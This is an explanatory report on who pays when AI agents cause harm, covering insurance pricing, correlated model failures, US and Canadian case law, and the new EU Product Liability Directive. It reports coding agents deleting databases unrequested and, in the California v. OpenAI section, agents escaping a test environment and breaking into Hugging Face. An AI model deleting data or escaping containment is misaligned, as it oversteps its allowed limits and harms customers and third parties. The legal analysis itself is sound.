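Tests work well for common errors, such as a chatbot giving wrong answers, but poorly for rare disasters. Suppose the insurer runs 10,000 realistic tasks and sees no deletions. It can then be about 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the true rate is below roughly one in 3,300. At that rate, 20,000 tasks a year would produce about six deletions, costing $600,000, or 300 times the expected loss in the example. The insurer could use harder tests, such as leaving a powerful key where the agent will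 find it, but it would then have to estimate how often agents find such keys in real work.

An insurer can also ask about safeguards directly. The paper's questions include whether the agent only recommends actions or carries them out, how much a person oversees it, what it can access and whether the company can reverse the agent's changes. The paper also mentions the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: processing untrusted material, accessing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. This rule mainly protects against attackers who hide instructions in untrusted material. An agent could comply with it and still delete the dental records by mistake, because deleting them requires only the power to make changes.

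A customer must be able to prove the answers it gives its insurer. Trout and colleagues point out that a lapsed or misrepresented certificate can give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim. If the dental company told its insurer that a person approves every deletion, and an engineer later switched approvals off, the insurer could refuse a claim even though the company had paid its premiums.

### Pricing each task from its record

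*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, by researchers at universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, bases insurance prices on logs of what an agent did during individual tasks. Its method sorts every action into a category, such as reading, writing or deleting, then scores it on five measures: how irreversible it is, how far the damage could spread, how uncertain its effects are, how late in the task it comes and how clearly the agent caused it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others and is zero for actions that only read data, so those actions add no risk. The method combines these scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the cost of claims.

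The researchers tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks for four kinds of customer and on records of 1,000 real coding-agent runs. A single price for everyone using the same product missed the estimated cost by an average of $17,700 per simulated task. Pricing from traces reduced the error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial businesses underpaid by up to $55,000.

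Accurate prices did not prevent any losses. The average loss in the worst 5% of tasks fell only when the method also stopped risky actions for review. On the real coding runs, these stops reduced that average by 72%, with 18.8% of tasks reviewed. A panel of AI reviewers achieved similar protection but reviewed 51.3% of tasks. Insurers may therefore improve safety more by requiring a review before a deletion than by calculating the right premium.

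The size of these results depends heavily on the paper's assumptions. No insurer had paid any of the losses. Fixed rules assigned their dollar amounts using much of the same information as the pricing method, so a small pricing error is not surprising. The paper also assumed how much of a loss each review would prevent. An expert audit found that 295 of 300 labels needed no change, which suggests the rules are reasonable, but the paper acknowledges that the audit does not confirm the dollar amounts.

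The risk score performed less well when the researchers tested it against real outcomes from 5,000 coding runs. Given one failed run and one successful run, it ranked the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test also covered failed coding tasks rather than damage such as a deleted database. The score may help an insurer decide which actions to review, but it is far too imprecise to support the $569 figure in practice.

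The paper makes a stronger case against charging everyone the same price. If cautious customers pay too much, they leave, and the insurer has to raise the price for the riskier ones who remain. This process, called adverse selection, left an insurer in the paper's simulation with mostly financial businesses. Real customers may leave less predictably, because a company usually knows whether it has good backups but not how often its agent makes dangerous mistakes, so it can't easily tell whether a quoted premium is too high.

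### Whether cyber insurers made their clients safer

Insurance can also make customers less careful, a problem called moral hazard. If an insurer would pay the whole cost of a deletion, the dental company would have little financial reason to keep outside backups. Insurers use deductibles, exclusions and required safeguards to try to keep customers careful. Cyber insurers have used all three for years, so their record is a useful test of whether insurers can improve security.

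Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers have reduced harm by improving security, but offer some evidence to the contrary. The best-performing 25% of large US cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) well below the market average. The gap between the best and worst 25% widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. The paper attributes part of this to better selection of customers, required security measures and advice.

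Loss ratios can't show how much of the gap came from better security. If two insurers with equally secure customers each pay $50 in claims, but one collects $100 in premiums and the other $125, their loss ratios are 50% and 40%. An insurer can also lower its ratio by turning risky customers away, which leaves those customers no safer. And some insurers will have a good year by luck, so the best-performing quarter of insurers would have lower loss ratios than average even if every insurer gave the same advice.

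The other evidence is a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This is more relevant because it measures losses rather than insurers' results. But companies that buy cyber insurance may already take security more seriously, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to insurers.

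Cyber insurers eventually agreed on some minimum safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues argue that competition delayed this. When competition is strong, an insurer that demands an expensive safeguard can lose business to one that doesn't. Insurers became stricter after ransomware losses rose in 2020 and 2021. Insurers of AI agents could likewise relax their tests whenever cover is plentiful, unless reinsurers, which insure the insurers, demand minimum standards.

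Agent mistakes might still be easier to insure than hacking. Cyber insurance can encourage crime, because attackers expect insured companies to pay ransoms. A coding agent that deletes the wrong database does so regardless of whether the customer has insurance. But insurers also need to learn from each loss, and evidence from cyber insurance suggests that fear of lawsuits leads companies to withhold investigators' findings. A tool vendor facing claims from several customers would have the same reason to keep its logs private.

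Cyber insurance also pays for only part of the damage, which limits moral hazard but leaves customers with large losses. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach.

### When one model fails many customers

Insurers can normally reduce their risk by covering many customers who are unlikely to have losses at the same time. AI agents weaken this protection because many of them use the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of deployments. A bad update from one provider could cause losses at thousands of businesses in a day.

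Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers who use the same model. In an ordinary year, losses average $1,000 per customer, or $10 million in total. Each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update raises the average to $50,000, or $500 million in total. The long-run average is $1,490 per customer, so premiums that only cover expected claims bring in $14.9 million a year, and one bad year would use up about 34 years of premiums.

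Adding customers does not solve this. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* shows that, as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches q(1 − q)D², where q is the chance of a shared failure and D is the difference between the average loss in a bad year and in an ordinary one. With the figures above, even with a million customers, the standard deviation of the average loss stays near $4,900 per customer, more than three times the expected loss.

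The insurer can charge extra to build a reserve. In the paper's simulations, under the strictest version of this, a year's premiums covered claims and administrative costs 79.8% of the time, up from 4.5%. The higher prices also drove away some buyers.

Some features of the market reduce the danger. Developers offer several models that fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues note that most companies building applications keep a second provider ready. A second provider helps during an outage, but much less when the first provider's model is still available and is deleting data, because the customer may not know to switch until the data is gone.

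For now, insurers mainly use low limits and exclusions to reduce their exposure to failures that affect many customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that originate in the underlying model, at least until insurers can measure the risk. This exclusion protects the insurer if a model update goes wrong, but it could remove much of the cover a customer thought it had bought, since the model chooses nearly everything an agent does. A later section considers other arrangements, including compulsory insurance and funds shared by developers.

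Applying the exclusion would also require evidence that customers often lack. The insurer might need to run the same request on the model without the vendor's software, then check the instructions, data and permissions the agent received. At PocketOS, the model initiated the deletion, but the token's broad access made it possible. An insurer could blame the model and refuse to pay. The customer's contract with the tool vendor already excludes the loss, so the customer would have to prove the insurer wrong or bear the loss itself.

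## Suing in North America: contract, agency, negligence and product liability

The deletion of the clinics' appointment records could lead to several lawsuits under different rules. The dental software company accepted Anysphere's terms, so it would mainly sue for breach of contract, subject to the cap and exclusions in those terms. The clinics and their patients have no contract with Anysphere or Anthropic, so they would have to show that a supplier was careless, supplied a defective product, or is responsible for what the agent did.

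### The economic loss rule

A customer whose contract limits its damages to $12,000 might try suing the vendor for negligence instead, but the economic loss rule usually prevents this. Under the rule, a claimant generally can't use negligence or product liability to recover a purely financial loss, meaning one that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. When the two sides have a contract, the rule holds them to the division of financial risk they agreed to.

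The US Supreme Court applied the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case in which defective ship turbines had damaged only themselves. The companies that chartered the ships could not recover repair costs or lost income in tort. If a turbine had burned down a warehouse on the dock, the warehouse's owner could have sued, because the fire would have damaged property other than the turbine.

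A deleted database, like the warehouse, was not part of what Anysphere sold. But data is not a physical object, and a court may see its loss as an ordinary business risk that software contracts allocate. In *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), a federal appeals court applied the rule against a pharmacy that lost data when its computer system failed. The dental software company would have a weak case because its contract with Anysphere specifically excludes liability for lost data.

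Customers have a better chance if the vendor lied. Suppose a vendor tells buyers that its agent can't delete anything in read-only mode, while its engineers know that it can. A customer who bought the tool because of that statement can usually sue for fraud and recover financial losses, but would have to prove what the vendor knew, probably from internal messages. If the documentation was wrong by honest mistake, the customer would usually have only a contract claim.

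The rule also restricts claims by people who have no contract with the supplier, because one accident can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of them. After a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of residents to leave their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property.

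The same court had allowed an exception in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979). A contractor renovating a restaurant's premises for the building's owner worked slowly, and the restaurant sued for the business it lost. The contractor could easily foresee that harm. Anysphere sells Cursor to anyone who writes software and may not know that the clinics exist, so a clinic looks more like the businesses near the gas leak. It would probably have to recover its lost income from the dental software company under their contract.

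But if the missing records led a dentist to prescribe a drug that a patient was allergic to, the economic loss rule would not apply to the patient's claim, because the injury would be physical. The patient could sue any company whose carelessness or defective product contributed to the injury. A supplier's liability in tort may therefore depend on what happens after the deletion, even though the same safeguard would have prevented both the clinic's loss and the patient's injury.

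### When a business must honor what its software says

A business that deals with the public through software is usually responsible for what the software tells people. In the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger C$812.02.

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website advised that passengers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced rate. A tribunal awarded Moffatt the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and C$125 in fees.

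Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. This is negligent misrepresentation, which can make a business liable for purely financial losses when it gives inaccurate information to someone it expects to rely on that information. Air Canada's defense based on its contract terms also failed, because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

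The case involved a chatbot that gave information, not an agent that took actions, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. Its reasoning, that a business is responsible for wrong answers on its website, would still apply easily to an agent that makes a wrong booking. But the ruling only settles whether the business or its customer bears the loss. Air Canada would have needed a separate claim to recover anything from a chatbot vendor.

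In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, also covers contracts made by software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about its terms. The drafters anticipated in their comments that artificial intelligence might one day let these programs act autonomously, and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

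If a clinic's purchasing agent orders 500 dental chairs instead of five, the seller can therefore argue that the clinic must pay for all of them. The act lets individuals cancel a mistaken transaction only if they made the error themselves while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and had no chance to correct it. It does not cover a mistake by the buyer's own agent. The clinic would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which could help if the seller should have realized that a small clinic didn't want 500 chairs.

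### When a vendor acts for its client

In law, an agent is traditionally a person or company that acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. An AI system can't be an agent in this sense because it isn't a legal person, but the company that sells it can be. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, is testing this idea.

Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and that they rejected his applications to more than 100 jobs, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not adequately alleged that Workday was an employment agency. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to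 Dismiss* (2024) let an amended version continue that July.

This time the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent. According to the law firm Proskauer, employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. The court's theory was about the company, which unlike its software can pay damages, although Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes the AI system itself as the employer's agent.

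The case became a nationwide collective action in May 2025. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly refused to dismiss newer claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says that the allegations are false, that its tools consider only job qualifications, and that the tools do not make hiring decisions. At the time of that ruling, more than three years after Mobley sued, the court had neither decided whether the tools discriminated nor awarded damages.

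Mobley's theory depends on discrimination laws that expressly cover an employer's agents. No similar law makes Anysphere liable for a clinic's missing records. The ruling matters more for AI agents that make a regulated business's decisions, such as which tenants to accept, if the relevant law also covers companies acting for that business.

In the June decision, Lin held that California's discrimination law could protect applicants in other states and countries, because Workday had allegedly broken it from its California headquarters. If courts read other California laws the same way, people harmed elsewhere might be able to sue Anthropic and OpenAI under them, because both companies are based in San Francisco.

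### When software counts as a product

An injured patient could also bring a strict product liability claim, which needs no proof of carelessness. Software companies often reply that these rules do not apply to them because they provide a service.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida largely rejected that reply. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. She ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

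*Garcia* concerned a chatbot, but its distinction between design and ideas suits agents quite well. A missing approval step is clearly part of a product's design. A deletion command is output, but it changes a database rather than conveying an idea, so a court would have less reason to exclude it from product liability.

The judge also accepted that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer. Under the Florida rules she applied, a component maker is liable if its component is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's model and supplied computing services tailored to the company's needs. Sharing similar technology with the public would not have been enough.

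A patient could likewise argue that Claude is a component of Cursor. Anthropic, which supplies the model, could respond that a general-purpose model isn't defective just because it sometimes makes a bad choice. Selling access on standard terms also involves much less participation in the finished product than Garcia alleged against Google.

The parties agreed to settle on January 7, 2026, and the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury therefore decided whether Character.AI was defective. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available.

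*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned after the May ruling that such early victories could give claimants false hope. The caution is reasonable because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume the claimant's factual allegations are true. The settlement also means that no appeal court will review the ruling. Even if other courts followed *Garcia*, it would do little for a business that has lost only money, because the economic loss rule also applies to product liability.

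### California's suit over agents that broke out of testing

*California v. OpenAI* does concern agents that take actions, although OpenAI was testing them and they were not working for a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16.

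The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a wrong that interferes with rights the whole community shares, through unsafe testing that put anyone with a computer on the internet at risk.

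Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly.

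The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and the profits from the violations. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements to individual consumers as separate violations. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could also cost it far more than the penalties.

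These remedies would do little for Hugging Face, which said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. It would not receive the penalties, and restitution returns only money or property that OpenAI wrongly obtained. The state does argue in its complaint that other organizations should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. If the state wins, better containment may protect potential victims in the future, but Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover the cost of its investigation.

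OpenAI has so far responded mainly in public statements. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had said earlier that the incident did not affect customer data or service availability.

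Other states' suits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT conversations. Boone counts at least eight states with such cases. Florida's suit, filed on June 1, 2026, includes claims for negligence and strict liability and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). It also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product could help people injured by AI agents, although agents work differently from ChatGPT.

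### Laws against blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). According to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the state enacted the measure in October 2025, after a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed it.

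The law doesn't create a new right to sue, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. If a patient sued, Anysphere could not argue that the agent had acted alone, but it could argue that the dental software company had left a powerful key exposed.

A jury could then divide the fault. Suppose the patient has $200,000 in medical costs, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the dental software company, 30% to Anysphere and 10% to Anthropic. California generally lets an injured person collect all financial losses from any one of the companies at fault, and that company must then recover the others' shares from them. If the software company were bankrupt, Anthropic could end up paying much more than its $20,000 share. For pain and suffering, each company would owe only its own share.

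Utah has had a similar law since May 2024. In consumer-protection cases there, a company can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement or carried out the unlawful act. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, mainly prohibits certain intentional misuses and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so a customer with a deleted database can't sue under it. California's law on companion chatbots lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but it doesn't cover coding agents.

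Federal action could weaken these state laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would instead create a federal product liability claim for AI systems.

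The effect of any federal ban would depend on its wording. A ban on state laws specifically about AI could remove section 1714.46 but leave ordinary negligence law in place. Courts could then reject the autonomy defense without a statute, as Rivers did in Canada before California had one.

### Whether existing law is enough

According to Li, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI agents lack intentions, the law should hold the people or companies behind them responsible. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats *Garcia* as a sign that existing legal frameworks can handle harm from AI without new doctrines. A California Legislature analysis of the autonomy bill likewise applied ordinary negligence to AI, under which developers and users are liable if they fail to take reasonable care in overseeing or deploying a system.

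Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that there is a "legal attribution gap": current technical systems can show that an agent had permission to open a database, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person validly gave it authority. They expect the problem to be worst when agents from several organizations work together, because courts would be too slow to trace the evidence. They propose registering each agent to a legal person, using an architecture they designed themselves.

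Blycha and colleagues agree that a company can't escape liability by calling its agent unpredictable. Foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, and published incidents have already shown that agents exceed their instructions. But Blycha and colleagues doubt that courts can apply this principle quickly enough, and with enough evidence, for it to be useful.

The PocketOS deletion only weakly supports the argument for a registry. Within a day, Crane knew which companies were involved, and a registry would not have shown him how to divide the fault among them. A registry would be more useful to an outsider such as Hugging Face if an unknown agent broke in and left no trace of who was running it.

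Existing law has a clearer gap where liability requires intent. The main federal anti-hacking statute lets some victims sue, but only over knowing or intentional access. If an agent breaks into a system on its own, the victim may be unable to show that any person intended it. Holding the company responsible for the agent's acts does not necessarily satisfy the intent requirement. The victim could sue for negligence, but would face the economic loss rule again if its only loss was the money it spent investigating.

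### Proving fault and paying for the lawsuit

In a negligence case over an AI agent, it is hard to prove both that the supplier was careless and that this carelessness caused the loss. Li notes that records of what agents do are sparse and that their behavior is nondeterministic, so the same request can produce different actions. An expert who repeats the engineers' request 50 times might never see the deletion again. A single deletion also wouldn't prove that Anthropic trained the model carelessly.

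A claimant would want the developer's test results, earlier complaints, and evidence that a practical safeguard would have prevented the loss, most of which the suppliers hold. A court can order them to produce it through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but usually only after the claimant survives a motion to dismiss. Even the California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

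Product liability can ease the injured person's burden of proof. In California, an injured person who shows that a product's design caused the injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The manufacturer, which has the test data, then has to prove the hardest part of the case. A patient could use this rule against the maker of a coding tool if a court accepted that the tool was a product.

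Railway's later 48-hour delay on API deletions shows that such a delay was feasible, but a claimant may not be able to use it as evidence. US courts generally do not allow later repairs as evidence of negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. California's state courts do allow this evidence in strict product liability cases. A supplier also can't rely entirely on its competitors having lacked the same safeguard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them either.

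Moffatt had none of these difficulties. The main evidence was a screenshot, no lawyer was needed, and the fees were C$125. The decision still came almost 15 months after the first refund request. Few applicants have sued over hiring software, which is a more complicated field. According to experts cited by Claims Journal, many may not know that an employer used AI, and lawsuits over new technology are complex.

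When losses are small, legal costs can make even a strong case not worth bringing. If each of the sixty dental clinics lost $4,000, their losses would total $240,000. Each side in a US lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so if lawyers and technical experts cost $300,000, suing Anysphere would leave the clinics $60,000 worse off, even if a court made an exception to the economic loss rule and awarded them the full $240,000. A fault that hit thousands of clinics could justify a class action, which spreads those costs.

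A single clinic would do better to sue the dental software company in small claims court. California lets businesses claim up to $6,250 there, and the parties generally appear without lawyers. The clinic could rely on its own contract and would not need to explain how a language model works. If the clinic won, the software company would have to pay. If the company then tried to recover the money from Anysphere, it would still face the cap and exclusions in their contract.

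## Claims and penalties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Consumers in the European Union will soon be able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless if an AI agent destroys their private files, but companies that lose a database in the same way will not.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that first reach the market after December 8, 2026. (The original text had December 9, which the EU corrected in May.) Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless an update counts as a "substantial modification". Where no more specific safety rule applies, that means an update that changes what the product does in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and that adds or increases a danger. Vendors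 and claimants may argue over how this test applies to software that changes every few weeks, such as an older coding tool that gets a new model in January.

### Who can claim, and for which losses

Only individuals can claim under the directive, although an insurer that has compensated someone can take over that person's claim. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work.

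| Loss after an agent's error | Claim under the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer pays €900 to recover deleted family photos | Yes | The data was private |
| A freelancer's laptop, used for work and at home, stops working | Yes | The laptop was not only for work |
| The same freelancer loses a folder used for work and at home | No | The data was partly for work |
| The dental software company rebuilds its records | No | It is a company, and the data was for work |
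| A clinic loses a day's income | No | The loss is purely financial |
| A missing allergy record leads to a patient's injury | Yes | The patient suffered a physical injury |
| A shopper's agent buys the wrong coat | No | Nobody lost data or property or suffered an injury |

Suppose the consumer with the photos lives in Munich. The consumer can claim the €900 because the directive covers the cost of restoring data. If a free backup had existed, the consumer would have no financial loss to claim. Photos that nobody can restore are harder to value, because the directive leaves compensation for non-financial harm to national law, and German law mostly limits it to cases such as injury. The vendor could ask the court to reduce the €900 if the consumer had carelessly approved the deletion.

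If the dental software company were in Munich, it could recover none of its $100,000 loss under the directive. It could still sue Anysphere for breach of contract, but the vendor's cap and exclusions would apply. The contracts therefore still determine who bears most commercial losses. The European Union explains in the directive's recitals, the introductory statements of purpose, that it wanted to compensate people rather than companies and to avoid too many lawsuits over data. This reasoning is least convincing for the freelancer, who may have accepted the same online terms as a consumer and had no more power to change them.

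Consumers also get nothing for purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

### When an agent is defective

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and treats companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers. In the US, the parties in *Garcia* disputed whether a chatbot app was a product. The directive exempts free, open-source software if its developer supplies it outside a business, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

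A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers how people can be expected to use it, how it interacts with other products and whether it keeps learning. According to the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior, and warnings alone do not make a defective product safe. So if a consumer agent wipes folders, the vendor could not defend it merely by pointing to a notice that AI makes mistakes.

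Foreseeable use also includes some carelessness, and the recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A consumer who approves forty harmless commands and then approves a dangerous one without reading it seems similar. A court could decide that the approval screen should have made the dangerous command stand out.

A later improvement doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. If a vendor adds a 48-hour deletion delay, as Railway did, a claimant needs other evidence that the public was entitled to expect one.

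The vendor can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the vendor controlled the product. It would struggle to prove this about unrequested deletions, because Blycha and colleagues, among others, have already pointed to published incidents. It also can't argue that the defect arose only after the sale if an update under its control caused it.

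### Getting the evidence and proving the defect

The claimant must prove a defect, a loss and a link between them, but the directive makes all this easier than in an ordinary negligence case.

The Munich consumer would first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the request to sort the photos and the empty folder. The court must then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can restrict access to trade secrets and require the vendor to present technical records in an understandable form. The vendor can also ask for evidence, including the consumer's settings and approvals.

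If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the consumer suffered, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The consumer could argue that deleting photos instead of sorting them is an obvious malfunction. The vendor might reply that the agent misunderstood a vague request. Courts have yet to decide such a case under the new rules.

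A further presumption, which may prove more useful, applies if the consumer still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure. The consumer then need only show that a defect, or its link to the loss, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and claimants need not explain how the AI system works. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, and a good log of what the agent did would help, which gives vendors a reason to keep one.

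The disclosure duty applies to defendants, so a consumer who needs the model developer's test results has a reason to sue the developer as well as the tool vendor.

### How the vendor and the developer share the bill

If a defective model makes a tool defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the vendor or the developer. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the person can also sue its importer or authorized representative there. A vendor is responsible for a plug-in only if it supplied the plug-in or agreed to its integration, and merely making a connection technically possible does not count as agreement.

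The model's developer can avoid liability by proving that the tool's design, or the tool vendor's instructions, caused the defect. Anthropic might argue this if Cursor skipped an approval step. The consumer could still collect from Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor.

Contracts cannot exclude or limit liability to the injured person, and national laws cannot cap it. A vendor that has paid a consumer can seek reimbursement under national law from others who are liable, but the directive does not cancel the limits the vendor accepted in its contract with the developer.

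Suppose a faulty model update destroys the private data of 1,000 consumers, who each spend €500 on recovery. They collect €500,000 from the tool vendor. If the vendor's contract with the model developer validly caps the developer's liability at the €200,000 the vendor paid for the model last year, the vendor bears at least €300,000. The consumers could instead collect the whole sum from the developer, since the cap doesn't bind them. The developer might then ask the vendor for a contribution. Who finally pays could depend on whom the consumers sued first, unless the contract covers both situations.

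The directive expressly protects one group of suppliers, small software companies, from reimbursement claims. A manufacturer that uses such a company's component can agree not to seek reimbursement from it. This could help a startup that sells a plug-in to a large vendor, but Anthropic and OpenAI are far too big to qualify.

### Where the directive is already national law

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress. Baird (2026) listed the same three in September as having finished.

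Germany has since joined them. Its parliamentary vote was on October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law passed and applies from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, by contrast, the government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

These delays matter because a directive binds governments, not companies. A consumer in Vienna generally can't enforce it directly against a vendor, even if Austria is late in passing the law that implements it. Austrian courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the consumer may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

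National laws will also differ somewhat. Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden propose milder wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier to get the presumption for complex products. Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. Both individuals and companies could have used the law.

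The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The Commission had also said it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, from the center-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

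The proposal would have done little for the dental software company's claim against Anysphere, because it didn't cover claims for breach of contract. It would have helped people outside the contract more, but they would still have had to prove fault. It also wouldn't have given them a right to compensation for losses that national law didn't already cover.

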